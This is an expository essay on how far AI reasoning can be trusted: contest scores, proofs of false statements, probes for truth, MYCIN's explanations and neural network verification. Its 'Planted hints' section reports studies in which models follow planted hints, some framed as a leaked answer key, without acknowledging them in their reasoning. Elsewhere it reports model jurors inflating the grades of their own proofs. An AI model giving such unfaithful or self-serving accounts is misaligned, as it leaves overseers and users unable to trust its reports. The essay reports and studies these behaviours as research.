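The scores were soon out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same two research institutes, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 contest and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. It puts the previous year's best score at just below 5%, counting only models released before the 2025 contest. (Petrov and colleagues also count Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 25%, as available before the problems became public.)

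A jury of three language models graded the 2026 proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The reviewers barely changed the jury's joint marks, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 73.8% to 74.4% and leaving GPT-5.4's at 95.2%. Some individual jurors were much too generous, including with their own proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own proofs 58.9%, compared with 47.0% after the review, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own 85.7%. This was still an improvement on 2025, when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points and human graders gave them 0.9. But the reviewers started from the jury's marks and may have been influenced by them, so the close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent gradings would be.

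The official jury of the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, graded several sets of proofs knowing that language models had written them. A system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that the organisers received the AI solutions for grading and that nobody helped the models during the test. The article also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models and announced full marks for all of them, though his claim is weaker evidence because he ran the test himself.

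### Proofs of false statements

Contest problems that ask for a proof are nearly always provable, so a model has little need to consider whether the statement is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test, BrokenArXiv, that requires models to consider this. The researchers altered 87 claims from recent mathematics papers so that each was false if the original paper was right, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper had disproved. They then asked models to prove the altered claims. A model passed if it identified the claim as false or admitted that it could not prove it.

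| Model | Final-answer contests | 2026 olympiad proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are only four points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs, so a model's answer score remains a poor guide to the quality of its proofs. Although GPT-5.4 writes nearly perfect olympiad proofs, it claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. Because the statements are false, each of these "proofs" must contain an invalid step or a false premise. A theorem prover with sound rules and true axioms would never produce such a proof, but the way GPT-5.4 writes proofs does not guarantee that its steps are valid, however good they usually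 are.

The exact numbers call for some caution. With 87 statements, Hoeffding's margin is nearly 15 points, so the order of the weaker models could be due to chance. The prompt also asked for a proof, and a model may attempt one even when it could have recognised the statement as false if asked neutrally. Grading is probably not a major source of error, because the automated judge only had to determine whether the model was attempting a proof, and the researchers checked many of its decisions and found them almost perfectly accurate.

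### Mazes with the wrong working

Experts must check the steps of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which makes large experiments on those steps difficult. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which a program can check every step. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters, small by current standards, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

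The working for each maze came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it reaches a total, which is the number of steps from the start plus the number that would remain to the goal if there were no walls. A cell 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, gets 4 + (3 + 2) = 9. The algorithm repeatedly explores from the cell with the lowest total. Its trace lists every cell it adds to its search or finishes with, and the networks learned to write such a trace before giving a path.

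A trace is invalid if it contains even one illegal operation, such as entering a wall, or if the path differs from the one the trace leads to. A valid trace therefore always comes with a correct path, though a correct path can also follow an invalid trace.

One network trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces. A second trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with the traces shuffled so that each maze came with the trace for a different one. A third trained on the paths without any traces.

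| Training data | Correct paths on new mazes | Share of those with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |

On mazes without loops, the network trained on swapped traces never wrote valid working for a maze it solved, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the network trained on correct traces. On a type of maze with loops, training on swapped traces led to 89.1% of mazes being solved, compared with 56.2% after training on correct ones. Swapping only a small proportion of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the proportion approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent training data mattered more than whether the traces were correct, but they don't claim to know why irrelevant traces help.

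Training on correct traces did not reliably teach the algorithm either. Another network trained on 50,000 mazes that A* could solve with moderately long traces. It solved 67.8% of new mazes of similar difficulty, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of the hardest mazes, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces, even though A* works the same way on easy and hard mazes.

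Rewarding only the answers can make the steps worse. The researchers trained the networks further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended only on the path. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

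For small networks trained on one task, then, writing something before the answer can help greatly even if the written steps are wrong. This doesn't show that the steps are irrelevant in large language models. Those models learn from a vast range of human explanations, and what they write is rarely about an entirely different problem. Valmeekam and colleagues did fine-tune a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and got largely consistent results, but they acknowledge that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating such text as thought, likewise accepts that the traces of general reasoning models may be out of direct reach for this kind of evaluation. Valmeekam and colleagues' own conclusion is that written steps need not have a meaning people can interpret, not that they never do. (Whether the steps reflect a model's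 internal computation is a separate question.)

### Believable conclusions

In a natural-language inference test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If a nurse gives Ann a tablet, it follows that Ann gets a tablet, but not that she swallows it. People assign the labels, often based on what a reader would reasonably assume, so the labels only approximate entailment.

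Early networks did well on these tests partly by using shortcuts. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could correctly label about 67% of the pairs in a widely used test from the second sentence alone, compared with about a third by guessing. An adversarial test includes cases in which such shortcuts fail. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published one in 2019, in which a typical pair was "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". Every word of the second sentence is in the first, but the second doesn't follow from the first, and networks of the time usually answered that it did.

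World knowledge can also mislead a judge of validity. Consider two arguments about antibiotics:

- All penicillins are antibiotics. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic. Therefore amoxicillin is a penicillin.
- All antibiotics are penicillins. Doxycycline is an antibiotic. Therefore doxycycline is a penicillin.

The argument about amoxicillin has a true conclusion but is invalid, because replacing amoxicillin with doxycycline keeps its premises true and makes its conclusion false. The argument about doxycycline is valid, although its conclusion and one of its premises are false. A system that labels arguments valid if their conclusions are believable and invalid otherwise will get both wrong. It would still score 90% on a test in which believability and validity agree in 90 of 100 arguments, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of matching and conflicting cases.

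Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that both people and language models let world knowledge interfere with judgements of validity. Lappin, in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, describes an experiment in which wording also affected performance. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did better on optimisation problems, such as fitting the most items into a knapsack with a weight limit, when the problems were in textbook form than when the same problems were in everyday language. Much of this evidence concerns models that are now old. The BrokenArXiv results suggest that 2026 models can still accept a false claim too readily, but BrokenArXiv does not test content bias directly, because the models had to assess a research claim, not an argument from stated premises.

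### The standard of comparison

Lappin argues that language models learn superficial patterns of inference without acquiring stable, deep reasoning abilities, and that they are unreliable under adversarial testing. The two studies he cites for this unreliability date from 2019 and 2021, before the models that now write olympiad proofs. His claim about verdicts therefore needs newer evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 contest results if applied to valid steps in mathematics. BrokenArXiv gives him better support, since a model with stable reasoning abilities should not go from writing nearly perfect proofs to frequently writing false ones when the statement is untrue.

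Griffiths and colleagues ask instead whether networks do as well as people on the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. One is compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that networks lack this ability, and used this to argue that minds are symbolic. Another is productivity, the ability to produce and handle new structures. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks also used to need far more examples than people to learn a new rule, but meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks, has enabled some to learn new formal languages from a few examples.

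Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks and people are comparable on these abilities when judged by the same empirical standards. Some of their evidence is informal, such as the impression that conversations with language models do not reveal the odd gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn expected. They also report that language models can respond differently to a dangerous request because of a misspelling or a change in capital letters, and that many networks have trouble with sequences longer than those in training. But they point out that people also struggle with some long sentences, and that it would be unfair to hold a network to a standard of perfect rule-following that no person meets.

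This is reasonable if the aim is to explain human thought, since a network that makes mistakes similar to people's may be a better account of the mind than a flawless logical system. But matching people doesn't make an inference valid. People and networks are both wrong when they classify the amoxicillin argument as valid because its conclusion is true.

The two papers disagree less about guarantees than about reasoning ability. Griffiths and colleagues think that a symbolic system can describe the problem a network is solving, while the network only approximates that system, and that the approximation can be extremely good without being perfect. Such a network could give right verdicts and write valid steps in almost every case, but it would still lack a rule that guarantees the next step. Lappin proposes adding one from outside, and favours hybrids in which the network and a symbolic system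 remain separate. In the optimisation experiment, GPT-4o did much better when it translated the problem into a formal program and passed it to a conventional solver, but the same arrangement worked poorly with Llama. The solver works only on the problem as the language model has written it, so if the translation is wrong, the solver can correctly solve a problem other than the one intended.

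## What can be read from a proof and from a network

Someone who reads the solver's input can notice such a mistranslation, because each line has a definite meaning. A rule base can be inspected in the same way, because Tarskian semantics gives every stored sentence truth conditions, and an inspector can ask whether each sentence is true. A network's weights and activity have no such conditions, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they stand for, if anything.

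### From a false conclusion to a false premise

Suppose Ann takes amoxicillin by mistake and has no reaction, and an allergist then confirms that she can safely have it. The program's conclusion, that she may not have amoxicillin, was false. If the program's rules of inference are sound, at least one of the three premises must be false, and the hospital can check them one by one. If all three are true, the program must have made an invalid step.

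The same method works for long derivations, once somebody has noticed that the conclusion is false. The inspector starts at that conclusion and checks the lines it came from. If they are all true, the step is invalid. If one is false, she moves to that line and repeats the check, until she reaches an invalid step or a false premise. If each line comes from two earlier ones and the conclusion is 20 steps from the premises, she needs at most 40 checks, even though the derivation may contain two million lines. Lines that rest on a temporary assumption need more care.

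### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

McDermott wanted systems that people could understand as well as see work, and MYCIN's developers wanted this for doctors. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained itself. During a consultation it built a "history tree" with an entry for each goal, such as identifying an organism. Each entry recorded which question MYCIN had asked or which rules it had tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, why not.

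In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types "WHY". The program finds the current goal in its tree of goals and prints the rule that requires the answer, Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions are already established: the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. The doctor types "WHY" again, and the program moves up one goal, which is to identify the organism using Rule 003. That rule requires the organism's family.

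The "HOW" command traces the reasoning in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its premises. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism lives without oxygen, 0.2. If the doctor asks how it established the staining result, which is a premise, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The doctor can then go back to the laboratory report.

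The developers built all the rules from about 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks, so the program could translate any rule into English, including new ones, without a separately written explanation. It could also search the rules by their parts. To find out how MYCIN might identify *Neisseria*, a group of round bacteria, the program looked for rules with that name in the conclusion. One of these, Rule 009, requires a round organism, so the rod shape would explain why MYCIN had not used it here. The facility could do little reasoning of its own. A doctor who wanted to know whether two organisms were the same had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

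MYCIN's certainty numbers make it harder than in Ann's case to tell whether a rule is wrong. If Rule 037 suggests the Enterobacteriaceae and the organism turns out to be something else, the rule may still be correct, since strongly suggestive evidence is sometimes misleading. The trace shows the doctor which rule led to the conclusion, but she needs results from more patients to judge whether that rule is sound.

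### What a trace leaves out

Rule 037 also contains no reason why an infection from outside the hospital should point to gut bacteria. William Clancey, who worked on the explanation facility, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense knowledge about how diseases work, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. His best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can decide to give it anyway to a child with a life-threatening infection, but MYCIN could only repeat the rule.

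A programmer can add the reasons for a rule as further premises. A program that stored "tetracycline discolours growing teeth" could derive the rule and show the derivation. It would then need a reason for that premise too, and at some point the doctor has to rely on what she already understands. How useful a trace is therefore depends on the reader as well as the rules.

Other traces are too long for anyone to read. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a question about triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They showed that one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes. Reading it at one page of 2,000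 characters a minute would take about 190,000 years. A second program checked the proof, so mathematicians can be confident of the result. But the proof works through an enormous number of cases and does not explain why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

### Training a probe for truth

Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, grants that a network that diagnoses flu can contain the same information as a symbolic program's rule, but only implicitly. A doctor who disagrees with the network therefore has no sentence to point to, and Smolensky had concluded that one generally cannot trace a network's failure to a particular state. Researchers have since looked for states that distinguish true statements from false ones, mostly with linear probes, which are small, separate classifiers that take some of the network's internal activity as input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026),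 in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers. They gave the model 1,116 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", about half of them true. At each layer, they recorded the activity at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence, as 4,096 numbers per sentence.

The probe is a single unit like Ann's, with 4,096 inputs instead of three. After subtracting the average activity from each input, Poulis and colleagues adjusted the weights until the score was near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. They then tested the probe on 478 other sentences.

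In an invented example with two numbers per sentence, the true sentences "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" might give the activities (2, 1) and (2, −1), while the false sentences "Paris is in Japan" and "Rome is in Peru" give (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Only the first number separates true from false, so training raises its weight and leaves the other weight at 0. With weights of 1.5 and 0, the true sentences score 0.95 and the false ones 0.05. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction, here along the first axis, and activities further along it get higher scores.

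A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by replacing all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Probes for statements about animals then had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The trained model's probes had therefore found something the model acquired in training.

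### Interventions

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether a state matters, researchers change it while the network is running and check whether the output changes. In the invented case, subtracting 4 from the first number moves "Paris is in France" from (2, 1) to (−2, 1), the state for "Paris is in Japan". If the model then answers that the statement is false, the state has some influence on its answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this with real language models in 2023 and could make them treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

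In a similar experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to work out from its activity which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the network's internal state to represent a white piece on square e4 instead of a black one, its moves suited the altered board. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the change affected how the network played.

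Editing a network's weights can also have patchy effects. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses a study in which researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". By contrast, adding a sentence to a rule base changes every conclusion that depends on it, whichever term the question starts with.

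### Negation, new topics and new models

"Paris is not in France" has almost the same words as "Paris is in France" and the opposite truth value, so negation is a good test of whether a probe has found truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell failed this test. Its accuracy was above 80% on a set of common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated sentences, even though its training had included some other negated sentences.

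Bao and colleagues suspected that the language models, rather than the probe, were at fault. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes passed on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further to follow instructions. More capable models thus seem to represent truth more consistently. But passing on all six topics does not show that the probe was reliable, because passing only required an AUC above 0.5, which means better than guessing.

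A probe's results also depend on the layer it is trained on. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on activity from layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, using affirmative sentences, it classified new affirmative sentences almost perfectly but got almost all negated ones wrong, with an AUC near 0. One would expect this if that activity reflected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was around layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the change between these two patterns about half complete. That choice may explain some of the failures on negation.

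Some directions carry over to different topics. At layer 25, a probe trained on single calculations such as "37 + 15 = 52" also separated true from false statements about cities, with a mean AUC of 0.96. Yet probes often failed on harder versions of the task they were trained on. One trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three. Another, trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those longer lists scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained some information about whether the longer statements were true, but mostly not along the direction that the first probe had learned.

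Adding an instruction also changed the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. An inspector therefore can't assume that a probe will still work after the hospital rewords its prompts.

A probe trained on one model can't be used on another, although the training procedure can be. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers per layer, so a probe built for a model with 4,096 doesn't fit it. Even in two models of the same size, the same position need not play the same role. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They also can't rule out that a model encodes truth in some way that no single direction captures.

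### When to call a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a state should satisfy before anyone calls it a belief:

- Accuracy: it marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and meaning, so the verdict on "Paris is in France" is the opposite of that on "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing makes no difference.
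- Uniformity: one method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it in the way that actions depend on beliefs.

All four come in degrees, and none is enough on its own. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe trained on such questions might instead detect what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online. It would then fail in the cases where people most want to know what the model "thinks".

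Researchers can test a system for coherence without knowing the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent system should not put a high probability on both. However, a person could have coherent opinions and be wrong about everything. To test whether a model uses an internal state, a researcher might ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If the researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state is guiding the advice.

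By these conditions, the probe results support at most something like a belief about simple facts. Accuracy on such facts is nearly perfect, and the intervention by Marks and Tegmark is evidence of use, though only for questions about whether a statement is true. Coherence under negation depends on the model and the layer. Uniformity is the weakest, since a longer list of cities or a different prompt can make a probe fail. Herrmann and Levinstein expect uniformity to improve with better methods of reading networks. They may well be right, but that means the condition partly measures the inspector's skill.

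### Chalmers's log of thoughts

A probe classifies a statement that the inspector has chosen. Chalmers wants to know which propositions a system is working with, and how. He calls this propositional interpretability. The concepts "Ann", "allergic" and "penicillin" are equally active in a network for "Ann is allergic to penicillin" and "Ann is not allergic to penicillin", so detecting them doesn't identify the proposition. Even when the proposition is known, the system might be treating it as true, as a goal, or as an assumption for the sake of argument. To avoid debates about machine minds, Chalmers uses these notions so broadly that even a thermostat has a goal.

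The ideal is a "thought log", a running list of the system's goals and judgements with their probabilities. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, and the goal of making that move. A fuller version would also show which entries were the reasons for which others. MYCIN's history tree already keeps a similar record for a rule base.

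Chalmers finds that no current method produces such a log for networks. Each probe covers a proposition that somebody chose in advance, and training it requires examples whose truth is known. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, do not need a list of propositions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express the first one's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic applied one with 34 million units, around 100 of them active at a time, to its Claude 3 Sonnet model. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning people could recognise, and most of those stood for concepts rather than propositions.

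All of this depends on what makes a state stand for something, which Field found that Tarski had not explained. According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories appeal to what a state correlates with, what it causes, or both. Probes provide evidence of correlations, and interventions provide evidence of effects. Neither kind of theory is complete, so someone with full access to a network's numbers can still be unsure what they represent.

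### Planted hints

Language models also produce reasoning in plain sentences, which can be read without a probe. This reasoning is faithful if it mentions the considerations that led to the answer. Reasoning can be valid without being faithful, since a model can write a valid argument for an answer it gave for another reason.

Researchers test this by giving models hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. The models were either open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, or similar models from the same companies. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged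 relying on the hint.

This happened in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where one of the five hints in words had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. Young also used a second method, which counted any reasoning with certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and left the rest to a panel of three models:

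| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

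The two methods differ most on the professor hint. Reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds. Such reasoning contains the key phrase, but Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The overall rate by the second method was 82.6%, so a faithfulness figure means little unless the method is reported with it.

Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth hint added no words and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers changed to that option. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row would have happened without the hint, and none of those counted as acknowledged, the acknowledgment rate among changes the hint caused would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

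These rates are higher than in an earlier experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but his hints were more explicit and the model may have changed since, so the increase is not good evidence of progress. The kind of hint can also make a large difference. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that where and how the hint reaches the model matter too.

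Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rough count of key phrases, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Mentioning hints more often would not necessarily make a model's reasoning more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes attempts to increase these mentions by adding a fixed direction to a model's activity. The paper warns that the model might then write about a hint that had no effect on its answer, which would also be a false account. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the answer changed. How often it changed varied greatly between tasks.

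Researchers at METR argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning may be highly informative even when it omits a hint the model used. One plausible reason is that a model can follow a hint that names the answer without writing out any steps, while a long calculation is harder to do without them. But a doctor who reads a language model's reasons for refusing Ann amoxicillin can't assume they are the real ones. MYCIN didn't have this problem because its explanations came from the record of the rules it had used.

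### Questions an inspector can answer

The common view that symbolic systems are interpretable and networks are not is right in one important respect. A rule base with a trace shows exactly which stored claim led to a particular answer, so people can dispute that claim. For a network, probes and written reasoning give only partial evidence of this, and their results can conflict.

Depending on size and labelling, a network can be easier to understand than a proof. Anyone can see from the three weights of Ann's unit that a recorded allergy counts against amoxicillin, but a 200-terabyte proof is too long for a person to read. A rule base whose predicates all had names like "k7" would be as easy to trace as one with meaningful names, but almost impossible to dispute without a separate list of meanings.

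An inspector can test either system by changing something and running it again. To find out whether the network relies on Ann's ward, she changes that entry and checks whether the output changes. She doesn't need to know what any internal state represents. With the rule base, she deletes a premise and checks whether the program still derives the conclusion.

Finding a dependence that nobody suspects is harder than checking a suspected one. Someone inspecting a rule base can list every condition in the rules that lead to a conclusion, but they can't read such a list from a large network's weights.

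## Proving properties of trained networks

Nobody can read a list of dependences from a large network's weights, but a program can use the weights as premises in a proof. The weights and the network's additions and multiplications define its output exactly, so a claim about the output is a mathematical statement that someone may be able to prove. One example is the proof that Ann's unit never outputs "yes" for a patient with a recorded allergy. That proof covers every score the unit could produce, and it is separate from the unit's own calculation, which turns three inputs into a score without proving anything.

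The claim to be proved is usually that, for every input x in a region R, the network's output f(x) satisfies a condition. R can contain infinitely many inputs, so no test set can cover it.

### Bounds from interval arithmetic

Take a small network with the output

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose we want to prove that f is positive whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

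- x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7.
- x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.
- Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither.
- f is therefore between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves the claim. Now let x₂ range from 0.1 to 0.9. The sum is between 1 and 2 and the difference is between 0 and 1, so f is between 0 and 2. These bounds don't prove that f is positive, because they allow it to be 0. But the claim is still true. The difference x₁ − x₂ is never negative here, so f equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. The lower bound of 0 came from using x₁ = 0.9 in the sum and x₁ = 1.1 in the difference, although x₁ must have the same value in both.

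Interval arithmetic is sound, because the true output always lies within the bounds. It is also incomplete, because the bounds can be too wide to prove a true claim.

### Complete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the claim or finds a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the condition. It typically searches for a counterexample first. If it finds none, it computes bounds, and if these are too wide, it splits the problem into smaller ones. In the example, it could split the region at x₁ = 1. The lower bound on f is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in one half and 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 in the other, which proves the claim. Splitting at x₂ = 0.5 would not work, because the half with smaller x₂ would still have a lower bound of 0.

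A verifier can also split on a unit, treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as for 300 sentences in logic. Good bounds make most of them unnecessary, and the best verifiers get such bounds by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. Suppose x₂ ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, so that z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 1. In this range ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 0.2)/1.2. Replacing ReLU(z) by the line gives

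f ≥ (x₁ + 11x₂ − 1)/6,

which is lowest at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is about 0.17. The verifier has proved that f is positive without any splitting, and the bound is close to the true minimum of 0.2.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like the one above with splitting, and answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. These are some of its results:

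| Networks | Parameters | Claims proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predicted settings for power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

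The image questions concern local robustness, which means that no change to the pixels within a set limit changes the label. A proof of local robustness rules out adversarial examples within that limit. Other properties depend on the network's task. One rule for the aircraft networks is roughly that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no conflict" must stay within a fixed limit. For power grids, the predicted settings may exceed physical limits by no more than a set tolerance. Some networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts must be monotonic, which means that moving the sensor readings in one direction never moves the estimate the wrong way.

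The original checks on the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Size alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since the winner answered every question about VGG-16 but not those about much smaller transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The proposers had deliberately made the transformer questions hard by removing those that a simple method could prove. Even Llama-7B, a small language model by current standards, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

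Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. One benchmark includes networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Of two networks compared when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the more provably robust one classified 57.19% of the unaltered test images correctly. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these right. For 35.49% of the images, the verifier could also prove that no allowed change would alter the correct answer, so this second performance score counts only correct answers that come with a proof.

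### When a verified claim is false

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1, the exact answer. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that a network outputs 1 in exact arithmetic while the deployed program outputs 0. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding to find adversarial images for networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust. Some tools account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

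Rounding also makes it harder to judge a competition. In earlier editions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a claim, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample against a rival's proof.

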